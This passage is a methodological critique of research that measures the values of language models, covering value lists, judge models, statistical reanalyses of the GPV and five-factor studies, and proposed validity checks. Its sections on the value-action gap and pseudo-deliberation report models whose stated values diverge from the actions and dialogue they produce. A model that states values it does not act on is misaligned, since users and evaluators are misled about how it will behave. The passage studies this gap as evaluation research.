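The gap for hedonism is more convincing. Biedma and colleagues argue that hedonism and tradition have little relevance to language models, which lack personal experience and a culture of their own. But in one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a model's advice expressed the belief that art should bring joy rather than financial stress. Pleasure also appears among the personal values that Huang and colleagues extracted from Claude's conversations. Pleasure is more relevant to a question about someone's career than to one about a model's own values. So although ValueLex didn't restrict the answers to a list, its questions still limited which values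 came up.

Huang and colleagues' privacy rule, which removed very rare labels, probably affects small groups of users most. A value that matters mainly to speakers of a language few people use on Claude.ai may not come up often enough to stay in the results.

English labels add to the problem. "Filial piety" appears among Claude's rare values, perhaps partly because English has a standard name for it. The Korean word "jeong", roughly a deep attachment that grows through shared experience, has no standard English name. A judge model might label it "affection" in one conversation and "loyalty" in another, and both conversations would count as covered even though neither label recorded jeong. Ye and colleagues identified and measured values only in English, so their 123 labels may have similar gaps.

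Fixed lists can have language problems too. Chetvergov and colleagues gave models Russian texts and Russian instructions, but left the names of Schwartz's ten values in English.

### Four kinds of autonomy

An open vocabulary can seem to cover more than it does because it divides the values it registers into finer categories than a fixed list does.

Huang and colleagues have four labels for autonomy (personal, team, patient and learner). Schwartz's self-direction covers all four, so his list loses resolution here but not coverage. Advice to respect a patient's refusal of treatment gets the same code as advice to let a sales team set its own targets. "Logical coherence", by contrast, has no obvious place on his list.

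Researchers can also make a fixed list more detailed. *ValueBench* (2024) notes that Schwartz's ten values can be divided into 20 or 54 narrower ones. This would do little to help the list cover "logical coherence", because the narrower values span the same range as the original ten.

Narrower values might not separate the four kinds of autonomy either, since these differ mainly in setting. But a researcher can record the setting separately, as Huang and colleagues did by having a model identify the task in every conversation. Self-direction in a conversation about medical treatment comes close to "patient autonomy", so a study with a fixed list can get some of the extra detail in free labels by recording the topic.

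### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with a random sample of assistants' replies, including technical replies and replies in several languages. People would mark every passage that expresses a value and describe the value in their own words, without seeing a list or a judge model's output. Two people would code each passage separately, once with Schwartz's definition and once with Huang and colleagues' broader one. Researchers would then measure coverage against the total number of passages marked.

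Existing data can't easily replace this step. The ValueEval corpus that Yeste and Rosso used has labels only for Schwartz's 19 values, so a sentence without a label may express either no value or a value that isn't on the list.

Checking one list against others has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues compared their 140 moral statements with Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory and a third framework, morality as cooperation. The comparison revealed an uneven selection, with 69 statements in the region between openness to change and self-transcendence and only one in the region between openness to change and self-enhancement. But it was unlikely to reveal that "clarity" was missing, because all three frameworks describe human values or morals.

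The lists being compared should also have about the same number of entries. Researchers have already produced most of them in several sizes.

| List | Sizes available |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 4, 10, 19, 20 or 54 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5, 26, 266 or 3,307 |
| Ye and colleagues | 5 or 123 |
| Biedma and colleagues | 3, 6 or 197 |

A reader could compare Schwartz's four groups with the five in each of the next two rows, and his 19 or 20 values with the 26 groups from Huang and colleagues. Their clustering procedure could also produce ten groups.

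Vague categories cover more than precise ones, so a comparison can be unfair even when the lists are the same length. An entry such as "doing things well" would cover almost any reply and give very little information about it. Ye and colleagues' social responsibility factor is somewhat broad in this way, with 43 values that range from equity to accuracy. The test should therefore also measure how often two coders put the same passage in the same category.

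Coders and judge models would need definitions for all the categories and would answer yes or no for each. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of political texts, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of Schwartz's 19 values, so a passage can be assigned none of them. Chetvergov and colleagues' test couldn't measure coverage because it counted an answer without a valid value as a failure.

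The sample should also include passages that express no values, such as train timetables and error logs. If a judge finds values in 30% of these, its results for real replies need discounting. This check would have been especially useful in the test with 123 labels.

Researchers would then count the passages that people marked as value-laden but a method did not code, and publish examples. Suppose people mark 600 passages and Schwartz's ten values cover 480 of them, or 80%. The other 120 are more informative. If most of them are about clear wording, the two sides mainly disagree about what a value is. If many show an assistant being honest even though it loses the user's approval, Schwartz's list is missing something that his definition could count as a value.

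## Whether the scores measure values and predict behaviour

A method can find most of the values in a text and still score them wrongly. Ye and colleagues have published the most detailed tests of whether open-vocabulary scores are correct. They tested their named-value scoring method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), on blogs and then on language models, and later ran similar tests on their five factors. Each test compares the scores with an outside standard, so its reliability depends on the quality of that standard.

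### Agreement with word counts on 791 blogs

The standard of comparison for the blogs was the Personal Values Dictionary, which counts words associated with each of Schwartz's values. If both methods measure the same values, a blogger who scores high on one should score high on the other. For Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values, the correlations between matching scores were 0.09 for self-enhancement, 0.07 for conservation, and 0.04 for both self-transcendence and openness to change.

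Two unrelated scores usually show some correlation by chance. Across n blogs, that correlation falls within about 1.96/√n of zero 95% of the time, which is within 0.07 for 791 blogs. Only the correlation for self-enhancement (0.088) is clearly above this limit, while the one for conservation (0.069) is slightly below it. Even a correlation of 0.088 means that one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

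The weak agreement is probably not all due to chance. All ten correlations for matching basic values were positive, although those for hedonism and power were close to zero and the highest, for achievement, was only 0.14. A dictionary score should also correlate more with the GPV score for the same value than with any other GPV score. This was true for five of the ten values, compared with about one expected by chance. Among the other five, the dictionary score for hedonism correlated most with the GPV score for tradition.

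Unreliable measurement lowers correlations, but it can't easily explain ones this low. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two methods. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.07, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.14, which would make either method useless for measuring the values of individual bloggers.

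More likely, the methods measure different things. The dictionary counts how often a value comes up, while GPV averages how far the writer supports it. A blogger who attacks tradition in every post would score high on tradition with the dictionary and low with GPV. Ye and colleagues also blame the dictionary for ignoring context. In one diary entry, it counted "friendly" and "goal" towards the author's values, although the words described the author's deskmate, and it treated picking up money as a sign of power. If the dictionary makes many such mistakes, it is a poor standard, and agreeing with it would not have validated GPV either.

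As evidence of stability, Ye and colleagues report that 86.6% of the scored perceptions point in the same direction as their author's average for that value. But for most values, most perceptions are supportive, so guessing the most common direction without knowing the author would be right for 84.5% of them, based on the published counts. For answers from 17 language models, the two figures are 86.8% and 86.5%. Knowing which model wrote an answer therefore improves the match by only 0.3 percentage points, so these figures can't show that each model has a stable profile of its own.

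In a further test, men scored higher on the values that earlier research found men prioritise, and women scored higher on those it found women prioritise. Ye and colleagues call this predictive validity, but the test compared scores with gender, not behaviour. The result fits better as evidence of construct validity, which concerns whether scores relate as expected to other facts about a person.

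### Related values on 17 models

Ye and colleagues compared GPV with standard questionnaires and with ValueBench on language models. ValueBench turns questionnaire items into requests for advice, such as whether the user should believe that everyone deserves equal rights, and rates how far the reply leans towards "yes". They used four pairs of values that come from different theories but should correlate positively. The table shows each pair's correlation across the models. The last column is recalculated from the published scores without Vicuna-7b.

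| Pair | Questionnaires | ValueBench | GPV | GPV without Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance, discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Individualism, self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| Indulgence, hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Concern for others, benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

With 17 models, each correlation is very uncertain. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. A single correlation of 0.57 has an interval from 0.12 to 0.82. For 0.21 the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.63, and for −0.01 from −0.49 to 0.47. An average of four correlations is only somewhat more certain, because all four come from the same models.

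The models aren't independent either. Six are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and four other families have two each. The correlation between individualism and self-direction comes entirely from Vicuna, which has by far the lowest score on both. Two models gave no valid answers to most or all of the questions on Schwartz's values, so the questionnaire figures are based on even fewer models.

GPV has one clear advantage, which is that its correlations between values match Schwartz's circle more closely than those from the questionnaires and ValueBench. With the questionnaires and ValueBench, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively, even opposites such as power and benevolence. This happens when some models agree with everything more than others do. Ye and colleagues centred those scores to correct for it, but the pattern still didn't match the circle. With GPV, neighbouring values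 mostly correlated positively and opposite values negatively.

### What the judge learned in training

The correlations may come from the judge model rather than from the models it scored. Ye and colleagues suggest this when they attribute GPV's better results partly to "encoded knowledge". They say that their judge, ValueLlama, learned during training how values correlate and uses this to give more coherent measurements.

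That weakens the test, though it would be a strength if the goal were to interpret an ambiguous sentence. Suppose ValueLlama has learned from questionnaires that indulgence and hedonism are nearly the same. It will then give any sentence about pleasure similar scores for both, so the two values will correlate across models whatever the models are like. The test can't distinguish this correlation from one caused by a real tendency of the models.

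The scoring method adds to the problem. Each value had the same number of questions, but far more of the scored perceptions concerned achievement than power. This suggests that ValueLlama scored every value on the answers to all the questions, so one sentence could count towards both values in a pair. A questionnaire has separate items for each value, so correlations between values come from separate answers.

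Researchers could measure the judge's contribution by pooling all the answers, assigning them at random to 17 invented models and scoring those models. The invented models have no values, so any correlation between two values must come from the judge or the sentences. If indulgence and hedonism still correlated at about 0.6, the published correlation of 0.65 would be almost no evidence about language models. A correlation near zero would suggest that the judge and the sentences explain little of the published figure.

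Some evidence suggests that training doesn't force the expected pattern onto every dataset. When Ye and colleagues mapped the blogs' scores in two dimensions, values from the same higher-order group mostly clustered together, but conservation was farther from the other three groups than expected. For language models, even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether their values should form the same circle as people's.

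### Testing the five factors

In their later study, Ye and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis to test the structure of their five factors, which they had derived with principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds patterns in the data without assuming which values belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers first assign each specific value to a named factor, then check how well this structure reproduces the correlations between the values.

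For example, suppose "boldness" has a loading of 0.8 on risk-taking and "adventure" has a loading of 0.7. If the two values share only this factor, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If "order" has a loading of 0.7 on rule-following, and the two factors correlate at −0.5, "boldness" and "order" should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × −0.5 = −0.28. The analysis finds the loadings whose predicted correlations are closest to the observed ones and summarises the remaining gap as χ².

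Two common measures of fit are

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_0 − df_0)

RMSEA = √((χ²_M − df_M) / (df_M (N − 1)))

where M is the proposed model, 0 is a baseline model in which no values correlate, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of subjects. CFI shows how much better the proposed model does than the baseline, and 1 is perfect. RMSEA measures the remaining error for each degree of freedom, and 0 is perfect. The thresholds are conventions, and they vary.

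| System | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz, four groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Usual threshold for a good fit | At least 0.95 (0.90 is often accepted) | At most 0.06 (0.08 is often accepted) |

None of the three systems fits well. Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits better than Schwartz's, which is true when fit is measured by CFI but not by RMSEA.

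The two measures shouldn't disagree in this way if all three systems were tested on the same data. The baseline would then be the same for each, so a higher CFI would mean a smaller error and, with similar degrees of freedom, a lower RMSEA. But Ye and colleagues tested the five factors on half of their data and Schwartz's systems on all of it. The sets of values seem to have differed too. The reported AIC and BIC differ by k(ln N − 2), where k is the number of parameters. With 693 subjects, the published figures imply about 194 parameters for the five factors and 252 for Schwartz's four groups, which are the numbers needed for 92 and 123 values. Ye and colleagues apparently dropped the 31 values that didn't fit the five-factor system, but kept them when they tested Schwartz's groups.

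The test also put Schwartz's theory at a disadvantage because it used none of his questionnaire items. An embedding model assigned each specific value to the Schwartz value closest in meaning, so even "punctuality" and "multilateralism" had to be matched to one. Bad assignments would lower the fit even if his theory were right. A simple factor model also places each value in only one group, whereas on Schwartz's circle a value near a border belongs partly to both neighbouring groups.

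Holding back half of the data gives some protection against factors that fit only by accident, but less than it seems, because each model supplied 21 of the subjects, one for each prompt, and so probably appears in both halves. Ye and colleagues also resampled their data to reach the recommended number of subjects per value, which adds no new information. A more demanding test would build the factors from some developers' models and check them on other developers' models.

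### Predicting which models are safer

Both studies also tested whether value scores predict a model's score on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. A simple classifier learned a weight for each value, added up the weighted scores and used the totals to predict which of two models is safer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Study | Value scores used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPV study | Questionnaires | 56.7% ± 26.0 |
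| GPV study | ValueBench | 67.8% ± 20.6 |
| GPV study | GPV | 85.6% ± 14.1 |
| Five-factor study | Schwartz, ten values | 74% ± 16 |
| Five-factor study | Schwartz, four groups | 81% ± 15 |
| Five-factor study | Five factors | 87% ± 9 |

The spreads are large because each test was small. Ye and colleagues divided the 17 models into nine for training, four for choosing the best version of the classifier and four for testing. Four models form six pairs, so one mistake lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. The later study followed the same procedure. On average, the classifier got 5.2 of the six pairs right with the five factors and 4.9 with Schwartz's four groups.

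Averaging over 30 random divisions makes the results depend less on any one division. But all 30 use the same 17 models, so their results can't be treated as independent tests.

The number of weights may matter as much as their meaning. A classifier with ten weights can easily fit chance patterns when it is trained on nine models, which would explain why Schwartz's four groups did better than his ten values. There is a similar sign in the GPV study, where the best accuracy, 86%, came from six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures. Adding Schwartz's ten values to those six lowered accuracy to 76%, even though it gave the classifier more information.

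Ye and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of four value theories and reported the best one in their comparison of methods. Choosing a combination after seeing the test results tends to make it look better than it is. Hofstede's dimensions predicted safety about as well as the five factors did later, so safety prediction gives little reason to prefer a list derived from language models to one made for people.

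A more basic problem is that the GPV scores came from the models' replies to the benchmark's own prompts. Ye and colleagues drew 100 prompts from the data behind SALAD-Bench. If a model agrees to help with a crime, that reply affects its value scores, and replies to similar prompts affect its safety score. GPV was in effect summarising the behaviour it was meant to predict. The questionnaires and ValueBench did not use such replies, so the comparison was unequal.

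A fair test would use value scores computed from ordinary advice to predict safety, and compare them with a simple count of refusals. If the refusal count ranks the models equally well, the value scores haven't improved the prediction.

Ye and colleagues also used value scores to train a model, rewarding replies whose scores were close to values derived from human preferences. The model trained with the five factors scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness, compared with −1.40 and 2.13 for the one trained with Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues report no measure of spread, so these small gains could be due to chance.

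### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether the values a model states match the actions it chooses. It used 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 scenarios, which combine 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion. A model rated its agreement with a value in a scenario and, separately, chose between two descriptions of actions, one supporting the value and one opposing it. Each answer was an average over eight prompts.

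Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps, with F1 scores from about 0.18 to 0.56. But the answers differed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. F1 is much lower than this suggests because, as they point out, it counts only disagreement with a value, the rarer answer, as a positive case.

The published counts and F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how much a stated value reveals about the action.

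| Model | F1 | Mismatches | Chose the opposing action after disagreeing with the value | Chose the opposing action after agreeing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% | 50% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% | 65% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% | 10% | 1% |

All three models were much more likely to choose the opposing action when they had stated a disagreement. The stated values therefore give some information about the models' actions, but not enough to rely on. Always guessing that GPT-4o-mini would choose the supporting action would be wrong in about 16% of cases, no more often than predicting from its stated values. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which nearly always chose the supporting action, the same guess would be much more accurate than predictions from its stated values.

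A mismatch between a model's stated values and its chosen actions isn't necessarily an inconsistency. In one example, a model endorses loyalty but chooses to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagrees with them. The model may put honesty ahead of loyalty in that case, and such trade-offs are central to Schwartz's definition of a value. Choosing between two written descriptions is also a weak form of action. Both halves of the test use closed questions, so the results apply more to questionnaires than to values extracted from free text.

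*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gets closer to ordinary use by having models write dialogue. Across 4,941 scenarios, it finds consistent gaps between the values models state and the dialogue they write. The gaps appear in both proprietary and open-source models, even when the models reason explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue closed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. This is a reason to score final replies separately from the reasoning.

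### Labels and the people who hold the values

Researchers can test the value labels that annotators or models assign to texts against readers' own values. If a text expresses security, people who value security should rate it as more similar to their own thoughts. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, collected these ratings from participants who also completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The results matched the labels for only 5% of the texts sampled from ValueNet and 10% of those sampled from FULCRA, two existing datasets. Han and colleagues conclude that the labels that did not match probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

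That conclusion is too strong, because a text can be correctly labelled with a value and still be a poor questionnaire item for measuring it. "People should help a friend in need" clearly expresses benevolence, but nearly everybody agrees with it, so agreement doesn't show who values benevolence highly.

Han and colleagues used the same procedure to build a new test from 104 real questions with five answers each. On average, 46 people rated each answer. An answer is kept for a value if agreement with it correlates at least 0.3 with that value. A sample of 46 is small for this purpose. An answer whose true correlation is exactly 0.3 would pass only about half the time. Chance can also produce large correlations where no real ones exist. With 520 answers and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations, and if none were real, about 220 would still be above 0.3 or below -0.3. The study found 549,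 so a substantial minority of them may be due to chance.

The test's results also conflict with GPV's. Across 44 models, Han and colleagues found that achievement was among the lowest priorities, along with power and tradition. In the GPV study, all 17 models scored at least 0.87 out of 1 for achievement, making it one of the most strongly supported of Schwartz's values. Both methods are meant to measure the same value, but the models only partly overlap and the tasks differ. In one, models rate answers, while in the other, their advice is scored. Running both methods on the same models would show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

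### Judges from the same family

A judge may also treat some models differently from others. In Huang and colleagues' study, Claude labelled Claude's conversations. This overlap between the judge and the model being measured is easy to miss in studies that use several language models. In the GPV study, GPT-3.5 Turbo split the answers into perceptions and was also one of the 17 models measured. Kaleido, which supplied the value labels for the five factors, was trained on output from GPT-4, which was one of the 33 models.

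A judge from the same family as the model it scores could overstate a value, or it could treat the family's habits as normal and not mention them. Overstating caution equally in every model doesn't change their order, but the comparison is biased when the size of the error depends on which model wrote the reply.

In this invented example, two judges from different families mark the share of replies that express caution.

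| | Model A's replies | Model B's replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Judge from family B | 24% | 22% | 2 points |

Both judges put model A first, but eight points of the ten-point difference depend on which judge is used. The table can't show whether judge A overstates the difference or judge B understates it. Finding out requires human labels or several judges from other model families.

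### Four checks

Swapping the judge is the easiest check because it needs no new conversations. A study can rescore the same replies with judges from at least two other developers and report how much each comparison between models changes. Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they were trained on different data. ValueLlama and Kaleido, for example, were both trained on ValuePrism, so they may share its errors.

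Coding blind means hiding from the judge and any human coders which model wrote each reply and what result the researchers expect. Researchers should remove model names, phrases such as "as an AI made by" and any system prompt. Style can still reveal the model, so researchers can also ask the judge to guess which model wrote each reply. If its guesses are no better than chance, recognition of the model probably doesn't explain the scores.

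Another check is to induce a known value and see whether its score rises. Han and colleagues did this by prompting GPT-4o to hold each of Schwartz's values in turn. For universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction, the intended score rose more than any other. But when they prompted it for benevolence, the benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while the security score rose by 1.08. They infer that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The test could also be at fault, or the model's benevolence score may already have been too high to rise much.

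Blind coders could separate these explanations by reading the prompted model's free replies. If they see more benevolence but the score doesn't change, the measurement has failed, whereas the prompt has failed if they see no change in the replies. The other nine scores matter too, because a method that gives higher scores for every admirable value at once isn't measuring any of them specifically.

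Even a clear pass is limited evidence, because a model prompted to love excitement may use the word "exciting" in every reply, which any judge can detect. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also reports that the values a model expresses by default and the values induced by a prompt rely on only partly shared mechanisms. Training a value into the model with examples that never name it would be a harder test, and closer to how models acquire the values that researchers want to measure.

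The remaining check is whether the scores predict behaviour on new tasks. Researchers could score how strongly a model's ordinary advice favours security, then write down a prediction of whether the model will recommend backups or ask before deleting files when it works as a coding agent, and test it. The prediction should be more accurate than ones based simply on the average behaviour of all models or the model's general tendency to refuse.

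Such a study needs many more than 17 models if it compares one score per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, it needs about 29 independent models if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Different sizes of the same model don't count as independent, so few research groups could find enough. Predicting many separate choices by each model is more practical. Tim's rankings are an early example. They predicted choices between pairs of values on questions that weren't used to calculate the rankings, though these came from the same collection as the questions that were.
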